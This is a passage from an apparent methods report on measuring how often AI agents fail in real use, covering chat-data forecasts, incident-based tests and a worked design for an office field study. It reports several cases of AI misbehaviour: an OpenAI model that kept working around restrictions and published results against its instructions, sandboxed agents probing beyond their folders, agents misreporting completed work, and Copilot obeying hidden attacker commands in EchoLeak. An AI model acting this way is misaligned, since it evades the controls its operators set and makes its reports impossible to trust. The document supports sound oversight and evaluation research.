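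*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Ninety-five per cent of its forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). If the forecast was 10 per 100,000, the real rate might be anywhere from 1 to 110. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and misreporting completed work. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent were only a greeting.

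Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the categories involving deception from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, with an error about three times as large. A grader may need to see evidence of a model's doubts to judge whether the model hid them.

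Public conversations let researchers compare models from different companies on the same material. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour using invented scenarios, and the two rankings were almost identical. The agreement may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may instead reflect common faults, such as overconfidence. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

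An outside researcher can use WildChat to find common chat failures and roughly estimate how often they occur, but can't check those estimates because the real rates are private. The evidence that WildChat works for this comes from OpenAI, which chose the categories, built the graders, owned the production data and tested its own method. No independent replication of the main study seems to have appeared by October 2026. Another developer could attempt one with its own logs, and a positive result would show that the method doesn't depend on something particular to ChatGPT.

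### Turning incidents into tests

Replaying past use cannot reveal much about work that no earlier model could do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes until it got past. In one case, it published its results although its instructions said to share them only on an internal channel. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this kind of behaviour. Its staff found it because only a limited group was using the model and OpenAI was monitoring that use.

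Part of the difficulty was that many safety controls judge one action at a time. A series of actions can add up to something the user would never have approved, even if each action looks acceptable by itself. A short test, or a replay of a single reply, might miss such a failure for the same reason.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of the tasks where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed as low severity. It restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

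The model and its safeguards may well be safer now, but this is not a controlled result. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them helped. It also chose the tasks because the model had misbehaved in them. An agent that misbehaves at random in one run out of ten will usually behave well when someone repeats a failed run, even if nothing has changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly and that the model would not necessarily attempt the same action again. It did not publish the number of tasks or the number of actions caught. It also did not publish how much the model was used during the weeks without a serious incident, and an incident in those weeks would have been counted only if the new monitor noticed it.

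A fairer test would set some incidents aside before anyone designed the new safeguards, and run the old and new versions many times on the task from each one. Adding the changes one at a time would show what each contributed. Including ordinary tasks would also help, because a monitor that interrupts every run would catch every unwanted action but also interrupt harmless work.

Turning incidents into tests is still worthwhile. Tests based on real incidents can cover failures that a suite's designers overlooked, such as those without an attacker, which InjecAgent lacks. They can also show whether an old failure has returned. But developers may fix each incident separately and leave the common cause in place, which a commentary in the newsletter thezvi compares to sitting on a time bomb.

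Such tests probably also predict rates poorly. OpenAI's difficult prompts began in much the same way, as conversations in which earlier models had failed, and by March 2026 none of the models in the study was failing the extremism prompts. Meanwhile, the rate of extremist content in real conversations had risen more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, reaching 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

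## How to design and report a field study

Tests and past incidents are poor guides to how often an agent will fail at work, so measuring that rate usually requires observing the agent at work. Few researchers have done this. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on how developers build and maintain agents, and identified 570 contributions. The evidence for only 37 of these came from something like a field setting, such as real engineering work or sustained operation.

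An invented study, with made-up figures, can illustrate the decisions involved. A company gives 40 office workers an agent each for eight weeks. The agents read and send email, manage calendars and edit shared documents. Each agent handles about five sessions per working day, and the researchers record 8,000 sessions in total.

### The question and the unit

The design depends on the question. If the researchers only want to know whether the agent can leak a file, they could spend a few days attacking a single agent instead of studying 40 users. To learn why it leaks files, they would have to change one condition at a time, for example by requiring approval for attachments on a randomly chosen half of the agents. To learn what harm the leaks cause, they would have to follow up each one for weeks. This company wants to know how often its agents fail in ordinary use, so the researchers record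 that use and interfere as little as possible.

The researchers count sessions because a worker decides session by session whether to use the agent. The number of workers also matters. If none of the 8,000 sessions failed and the correlation between sessions with the same worker were 0.1, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.8 per cent. Studying 80 workers for four weeks would give the same number of sessions but lower the bound to about 0.4 per cent. More workers are therefore better than more weeks, unless the researchers expect behaviour to change over time.

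An agent's behaviour may well change over a series of tasks. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed individual agents as epidemiologists follow people, with the agent as the unit of study. They had 200 agents, built on nine models, work through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a sandbox, each keeping notes from one task to the next. They recorded "curiosity", defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task did not need, and "probing", defined as going beyond the folder, for instance by searching the rest of the system. Curiosity occurred in 32 per cent of the first six tasks and 19 per cent of the other twelve, while probing stayed at 17 to 19 per cent throughout. A study of only the first six tasks would have overstated how common curiosity was.

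Jiang and Colditz also found that the odds of probing were about twice as high if an agent had already shown curiosity in the same task (odds ratio 1.96, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.08 to 3.55). They estimate that preventing curiosity might prevent a quarter of the probing, if curiosity causes probing. That assumption may well be wrong. An agent that tends to look around may open the nearest unneeded files first, and locking those files might not stop it from looking further. The study adjusts for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, but an observational design can't rule this out. The 200 agents were also copies of only nine models, so the evidence about agents in general is weaker than a sample of 200 suggests.

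### Definitions, logs and judges

Before the study starts, the researchers write down what will count as a failure. An agent fails if it sends a message or file to someone the worker did not intend, if it changes or deletes something without instruction or approval, or if it wrongly reports that it has done something. The researchers test these definitions for a pilot week, revise them, discard the pilot data and make no further changes. If they could change the definitions after seeing the results, they might be tempted to exclude embarrassing cases. They publish failures that nobody foresaw in a separate list and leave them out of the main failure rate.

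Jiang and Colditz wrote rules that a program could apply to every command without inferring the agent's intent. Such rules make scoring consistent, but they can also count trivial acts. Listing the contents of a neighbouring folder counted as probing, so the 18 per cent of tasks with probing is not a rate of harmful conduct. For office agents, a program can check whether an email left the company, but it usually can't determine whether the worker wanted the email sent outside.

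The logs should contain the worker's requests, everything the agent read, its tool calls and their results, requests for approval and the answers, the model version and the agent's permissions. The researchers should also record the state of files before and after each session, because in the Cincinnati lab most of the damage was found only when somebody examined the files. Detailed records also help researchers find the cause of a fault. Ge and colleagues recount that users of Anthropic's Research feature complained that it missed readily available information. Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor choice of sources or faulty tools until they added detailed tracing.

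Even a detailed log may not show whether a session failed. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. A log may show that the agent emailed Anna Berg in accounts, but not that the worker meant Anna Bergman in sales. The researchers running the field study therefore ask workers, on the same day, about a random tenth of their sessions and any session a reviewer finds unclear.

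Two reviewers who had no part in building or selling the agent should judge the sessions without seeing each other's labels. They should report how well their labels agreed before they discussed the cases, both as a percentage and as a kappa. If each reviewer finds three failures among 600 sessions, but never the same ones, they agree on 594 sessions, or 99 per cent, but kappa is about zero.

Jiang and Colditz had a language model score every task separately from the rules. The model and the rules agreed on probing in 98.4 per cent of tasks (kappa 0.95). A human reviewer also agreed with the rules on all 50 tasks in a random sample, though a sample of that size cannot rule out disagreement in up to about 6 per cent of all tasks.

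Some cases will remain debatable, and a simple way to handle them is to report a range, as Kumar and colleagues do. In their registry, 33 per cent of the 380 records in which any AI system acted, robots included, involved realized harm. They then reassigned every record in which the AI system's role was disputed, first to get the lowest possible share and then the highest, which gave a range of 27 to 42 per cent. The office study could report its failure rate in the same way.

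### When the study stops

The study ends after eight weeks, regardless of how many failures have occurred. Stopping at the first failure would tend to overestimate the failure rate, because the study would sometimes end after only a few sessions. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, studies that stopped at the first failure and estimated the rate as one divided by the number of sessions would report about 1.7 per cent on average.

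Researchers intervene only to prevent harm. If they see an agent about to send the payroll to a customer, they have to stop it, even though this changes the record. They then count the event as a near miss and note who stopped it. Before the study begins, they also agree on what would suspend it, such as two agents deleting live records.

The vendor may replace the model in the middle of the study. The simplest solution is to ask the vendor not to, but a company can't always get this promise, and an outdated model may have security flaws. If the model does change, the researchers have two shorter studies and should report a rate for each.

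The plan should also state how many failures a comparison needs. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of monitors for programs that play video games or manage computing capacity, registered a minimum of 20 failures for some comparisons. One round produced only 11, and the paper lists its result as "undetermined". The paper also reports wrong predictions. One monitor was predicted to miss at most 10 per cent of the failures in one game, but it missed 4 out of 34, or 12 per cent. Without a plan written beforehand, a researcher could easily have described 12 per cent as roughly what they expected.

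### What the detector misses

Nobody will read all 8,000 sessions, so the company uses a language model to flag suspicious ones for the two reviewers. To find out how many failures this process misses, the researchers plant 50 harmless ones, for example by making an agent send a dummy price list to a mailbox they control. They hide the list of planted failures from the reviewers and don't count these extra sessions among the 8,000. A planted failure counts as caught only if the language model flags it and the reviewers recognise it as a failure.

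If the reviewers catch 40 of the 50, the sensitivity is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 67 to 89 per cent. Suppose they also confirm 24 real failures among the flagged sessions. Dividing 24 by 0.8 gives an estimated 30 failures, or 0.375 per cent of sessions. The uncertainty in the sensitivity alone gives a range of 27 to 36 failures.

An overall sensitivity can be misleading if the detector is much better at some failures than at others:

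| Type of failure | Planted | Caught | Real failures confirmed | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message or file to the wrong person | 20 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| Unapproved change or deletion | 15 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| False report of completed work | 15 | 7 | 14 | 30 |
| All, added up by type | 50 | 40 | 24 | about 41 |

The detector misses half of the false reports, which are also the most common real failure, so the estimated total rises from 30 to about 41. This estimate is uncertain too, because it relies on only 15 planted false reports. The interval for the detector's sensitivity to false reports runs from about 25 to 70 per cent, so there could be anywhere from 20 to 56 real ones.

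Planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones because the people who invent them often have the same failures in mind as the people who build the detector. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that records agent runs and removes passwords and similar credentials from the records. The software removed all 14 planted credentials, but according to the paper these were "shaped to match the scanner's own rules", so the test does not show whether it would recognise the credentials that a real agent comes across. Planted failures also tend to be clear-cut, while a real one may be hard to find in a long session that otherwise went well.

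Planted failures may be easier to detect than real ones. The researchers can reduce this problem by having someone who has never seen the detector write the planted failures, preferably by adapting real failures from the pilot week. They can also ask a reviewer to sort the planted failures from the real ones at the end. If the reviewer can do so easily, the sensitivity measured on planted failures probably doesn't apply to real ones. Planted failures may instead be harder to detect when workers' complaints are part of the detector, since a worker is more likely to notice the loss of a real file than of a dummy.

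A random sample of unflagged sessions avoids this problem, because it contains whatever failures the agents actually produced. *TensorBound* (2026) used this kind of check in a study of bug reports about the software that runs AI models. Two reviewers read 600 of the reports that a first filter had excluded, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's labels, and found four that belonged in the study. Scaled up to all the excluded reports, this gives about 45 missed reports, with an interval from 14 to 111. The filter had therefore kept between 70 and 95 per cent of the relevant reports.

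In the office study, the detector flags 400 of the 8,000 sessions, and the reviewers also read 600 of the other 7,600. If they find two failures among the 600, the estimate is that the detector missed about 25 failures in all, with an interval from about 3 to 91. The planted failures implied 6 or 17 missed failures, depending on whether the researchers separate the types. The sample is unbiased and compatible with all three estimates, but it is too small to show which is best. It would still reveal a large error in the estimates from planted failures. If the reviewers had found ten failures in the 600, the detector would clearly have missed far more than 17.

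The reviewers should receive flagged, planted and unflagged sessions in random order and without labels, because they may read a session more critically if they know the detector flagged it. If two people each read all 1,040 sessions at ten minutes per session, the review would take about 350 hours of their combined time.

### Red-teaming beside ordinary use

The researchers also want to know what an attacker could do, so they set up five more agents with the same model, tools and permissions, but with invented owners and separate mailboxes. Two red-teamers attack these for two weeks. They log every attempt, including failed ones, and record how many attempts each kind of attack took to succeed for the first time.

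Suppose red-teamers make 300 attempts, of which 18 succeed. Adding these to the 24 confirmed failures in 8,000 cases would give 42 in 8,300, or 0.51 per cent. That is not the failure rate under either ordinary use or attack, and the researchers could double it by hiring more red-teamers. The report should therefore give the two results separately.

To count red-team failures separately from ordinary ones, researchers need to keep the agents being red-teamed apart from those in ordinary use. If a red-teamer put a document with hidden instructions on a shared drive, an ordinary agent might read it weeks later and leak a file, and it would be unclear which count the leak belonged in. A curious worker may also try to trick their own agent. Researchers should label such sessions as tests and exclude them from the ordinary count, but report how many there were.

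Red-teaming an agent while also logging its ordinary use lets researchers check whether a weakness causes harm in practice. When the red-teamers find that a certain kind of calendar invitation makes the agent forward emails, the researchers can search the ordinary logs for similar invitations. If they find 900 and none led to a leak, the weakness probably needs a deliberate attacker, but if three did, it has already caused harm. If the company fixes the weakness during the study, the researchers treat the fix like a change of model and report the periods before and after it separately.

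### From a failure to its causes

Once the reviewers have confirmed a failure, someone has to find out what caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, offers a framework that separates three kinds of cause. In the invented case below, a worker asks the agent to send a draft contract "to Martin", and the agent sends it to the wrong Martin.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible cause of the misdirected contract | Records that could show it |
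|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools | The scaffolding passed on only the first Martin in the address book | Logs of the scaffolding and a history of changes to it |
| Contextual factors | How the user describes the task, which tools the agent has, and what information it can reach | The worker gave no surname, and the address book lists two Martins | The worker's request and the address book as it was at the time |
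| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent received both names and chose one without asking | The model's written reasoning and its actions |

All three explanations can be true at once. In the framework, system and contextual factors make cognitive errors more likely, and the cognitive error is the last step before the incident. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, such as repairing the scaffolding, adding surnames or making the agent ask when a name is ambiguous. "Cognitive" describes observable flaws in what the agent does and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

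Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan apply the framework to EchoLeak and show that the public record is not enough to explain why Copilot followed the attacker's hidden commands. Copilot may have failed to distinguish them from its user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the model's reasoning, the intermediate prompts and the documentation of Microsoft's defences.

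The framework works well for generating explanations but less well for choosing between them. Evidence for a cognitive error comes largely from the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what produced the action. The paper also acknowledges that some causes fit more than one category, and it doesn't test whether two investigators would classify the same incident the same way. The researchers running the office study should therefore be cautious about publishing a table of failure counts by type of cause.

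The paper distinguishes what an incident report should include from what developers and the companies running agents should keep in case an investigator asks for it. A report should include redacted logs and name the exact model and system version, the tools and what they allowed the agent to do, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The developer should keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers. It should also keep a record of changes between versions and of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

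How long the vendor keeps these records affects the office study. According to the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and it had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. With a 30-day limit, the vendor would delete the first weeks' logs before the eight weeks were over, so the researchers need their own copy from the first day. The paper suggests longer retention where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases.

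### Who may see the logs

Companies are often least willing to share the records that best explain a failure. Logs from office agents may contain a colleague's sick note or a customer's bank details. They may also show how an attack got past a safeguard, which would help the next attacker. The scaffolding and the model's reasoning can be trade secrets. Legal uncertainty also discourages sharing, since a thorough record of a failure may be evidence of the company's liability.

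Publishing redacted logs lets anyone check the analysis, but redaction can remove details the analysis depends on, such as the two surnames in the misdirected contract. Researchers can also invite outsiders to read the full logs on the company's premises, where nobody can copy them. To study causes inside the model, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan suggest giving investigators on-site access or a special interface that exposes some of the model's internals, but only for incidents serious enough to justify it. A regulator could also hold the evidence, since it can compel companies to share it, though its staff may lack the expertise to analyse an agent failure in depth.

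All the restricted options leave the public relying on a few people's word, so the paper calls for partial publication or regular reports on trends to an oversight body. For the office study, a sensible compromise is to publish one line per session, giving the week, agent number, model version, tools used and reviewers' labels, but none of the session's text. Two outside researchers then read the full logs of all confirmed failures and a random sample of other sessions. Their contract should allow them to publish any disagreement, because otherwise the company could use their names without accepting their criticism.

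### Consent, bystanders and security flaws

The 40 workers have to agree to the recording. They may find it hard to refuse a manager, so someone outside their chain of command should ask them, and those who refuse should still be able to use an agent. Workers should also be able to pause the recording. This makes the data worse, because they will probably pause it for sensitive work, where a failure would matter most. The researchers can log the length of each pause without asking for the reason, and report the total. They should also tell the workers at the start that some failures will be staged, and tell them afterwards which ones were.

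Asking workers for consent may change the results. If they know someone is recording them, they may check their agent more carefully or keep it away from risky tasks, and either would lower the failure rate.

Customers and colleagues who write to the 40 workers have not agreed to be studied, and the workers cannot agree on their behalf. A notice in the workers' email signatures warns these people about the study but does not obtain their consent. The researchers can reduce the intrusion by replacing names before the reviewers read a session, excluding mailboxes such as those for medical or legal matters, and deleting message texts once the coding is complete. They have to weigh early deletion against the need for later checks, since nobody can reanalyse a deleted message. Staged failures and red-team attacks must never reach outsiders the way OpenAI's tests reached Hugging Face. If an agent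 in the office study actually sends a customer's data to a stranger, the company should tell the customer, even if this draws attention to the study.

The study may also uncover a weakness that affects other users of the same product. The researchers should agree beforehand with the company hosting the study on who will tell the vendor, how quickly, and when they may publish. Reporting the flaw to the vendor first makes sense, as with EchoLeak, which Microsoft repaired after researchers reported it. The host company may not want the flaw disclosed, so the agreement should give it time to protect itself but not let it veto disclosure. If the vendor does nothing, the researchers can publish that the flaw exists and how severe it is, but withhold the steps for exploiting it.

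### What to report

Several checklists exist for related kinds of study. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) has 13 reporting items for people who build tests for agents, including open data, statistical significance and known flaws. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) lists what a paper should report if it claims that a tool or skill improves an agent. *AGENT-O* (2026) scores publications on healthcare agents by how completely they describe their systems, not by how good the agents are. A quarter of the score is for evaluation, including error analysis.

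The closest model for a field study is probably Jiang and Colditz's checklist, although their own study took place in a sandbox. They adapted STROBE, a 22-item standard for observational studies in medicine, and marked all 22 items as "addressed". Readers still have to check a completed checklist against the paper. In this one, the entry on whether the results generalise also contains the note "To be strengthened slightly", and the entry for an item that calls for unadjusted as well as adjusted estimates points to adjusted odds ratios.

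Field studies need to report dates carefully. Ge and colleagues examined a study that selected 21 past industrial cases from nine months of logs, and observed that a "nine-month log span is not nine months of deployment observation". Another paper reports 18 months of production use for a system built on MCP, but its study period begins in January 2024, ten months before MCP launched, so the 18 months may include time before the system used MCP.

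A study of a monitor for coding agents gives conflicting numbers for its historical sample, so readers can't work out how common the misbehaviour was. A four-month pilot of a testing tool gives clearer counts. Of its 23 alerts, eight were genuine, 12 were borderline and three were false. But the pilot can't show how much time the tool saved, because its comparison of investigation times combines engineers' recollections with times from system logs.

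The table lists what the office study should report.

| What to report | In the invented study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and observed hours | Eight weeks; 12,100 of 12,800 possible agent-hours | The span of a log can greatly exceed the time that anyone observed |
| Model and configuration versions | One model throughout; standing instructions changed on day 19 | A rate averaged over two versions may describe neither |
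| Permissions | Agents could send email but not make payments | An agent cannot show a failure that its permissions rule out |
| Users | 40 volunteers out of 65 workers asked | People who decline may do riskier work |
| Denominators | 8,000 sessions from 40 workers, with tool calls counted separately | Readers cannot calculate or compare rates without them |
| All attempts, including unsuccessful ones | 640 abandoned sessions; 300 red-team attempts, 18 successful | Leaving out abandoned work or failed attacks changes the rate |
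| Human interventions | Workers stopped an agent 212 times | The failure rate describes the agent and its supervisors together |
| Near misses | 11 failures that a person stopped in time | They show what might happen with less supervision |
| Coder agreement | Kappa of 0.71 before discussion | Poor agreement means that the count depends on who judged |
| Missing logs | One day lost for all agents; 31 pauses by workers | Failures may be more common in the gaps than elsewhere |
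| Conflicts of interest | The vendor supplied the agents free of charge | Readers can look harder at choices that favoured the vendor |
| Claims the data cannot support | No claim about other models, other companies or the effect of approval rules | Others will otherwise quote the rate as a property of agents in general |
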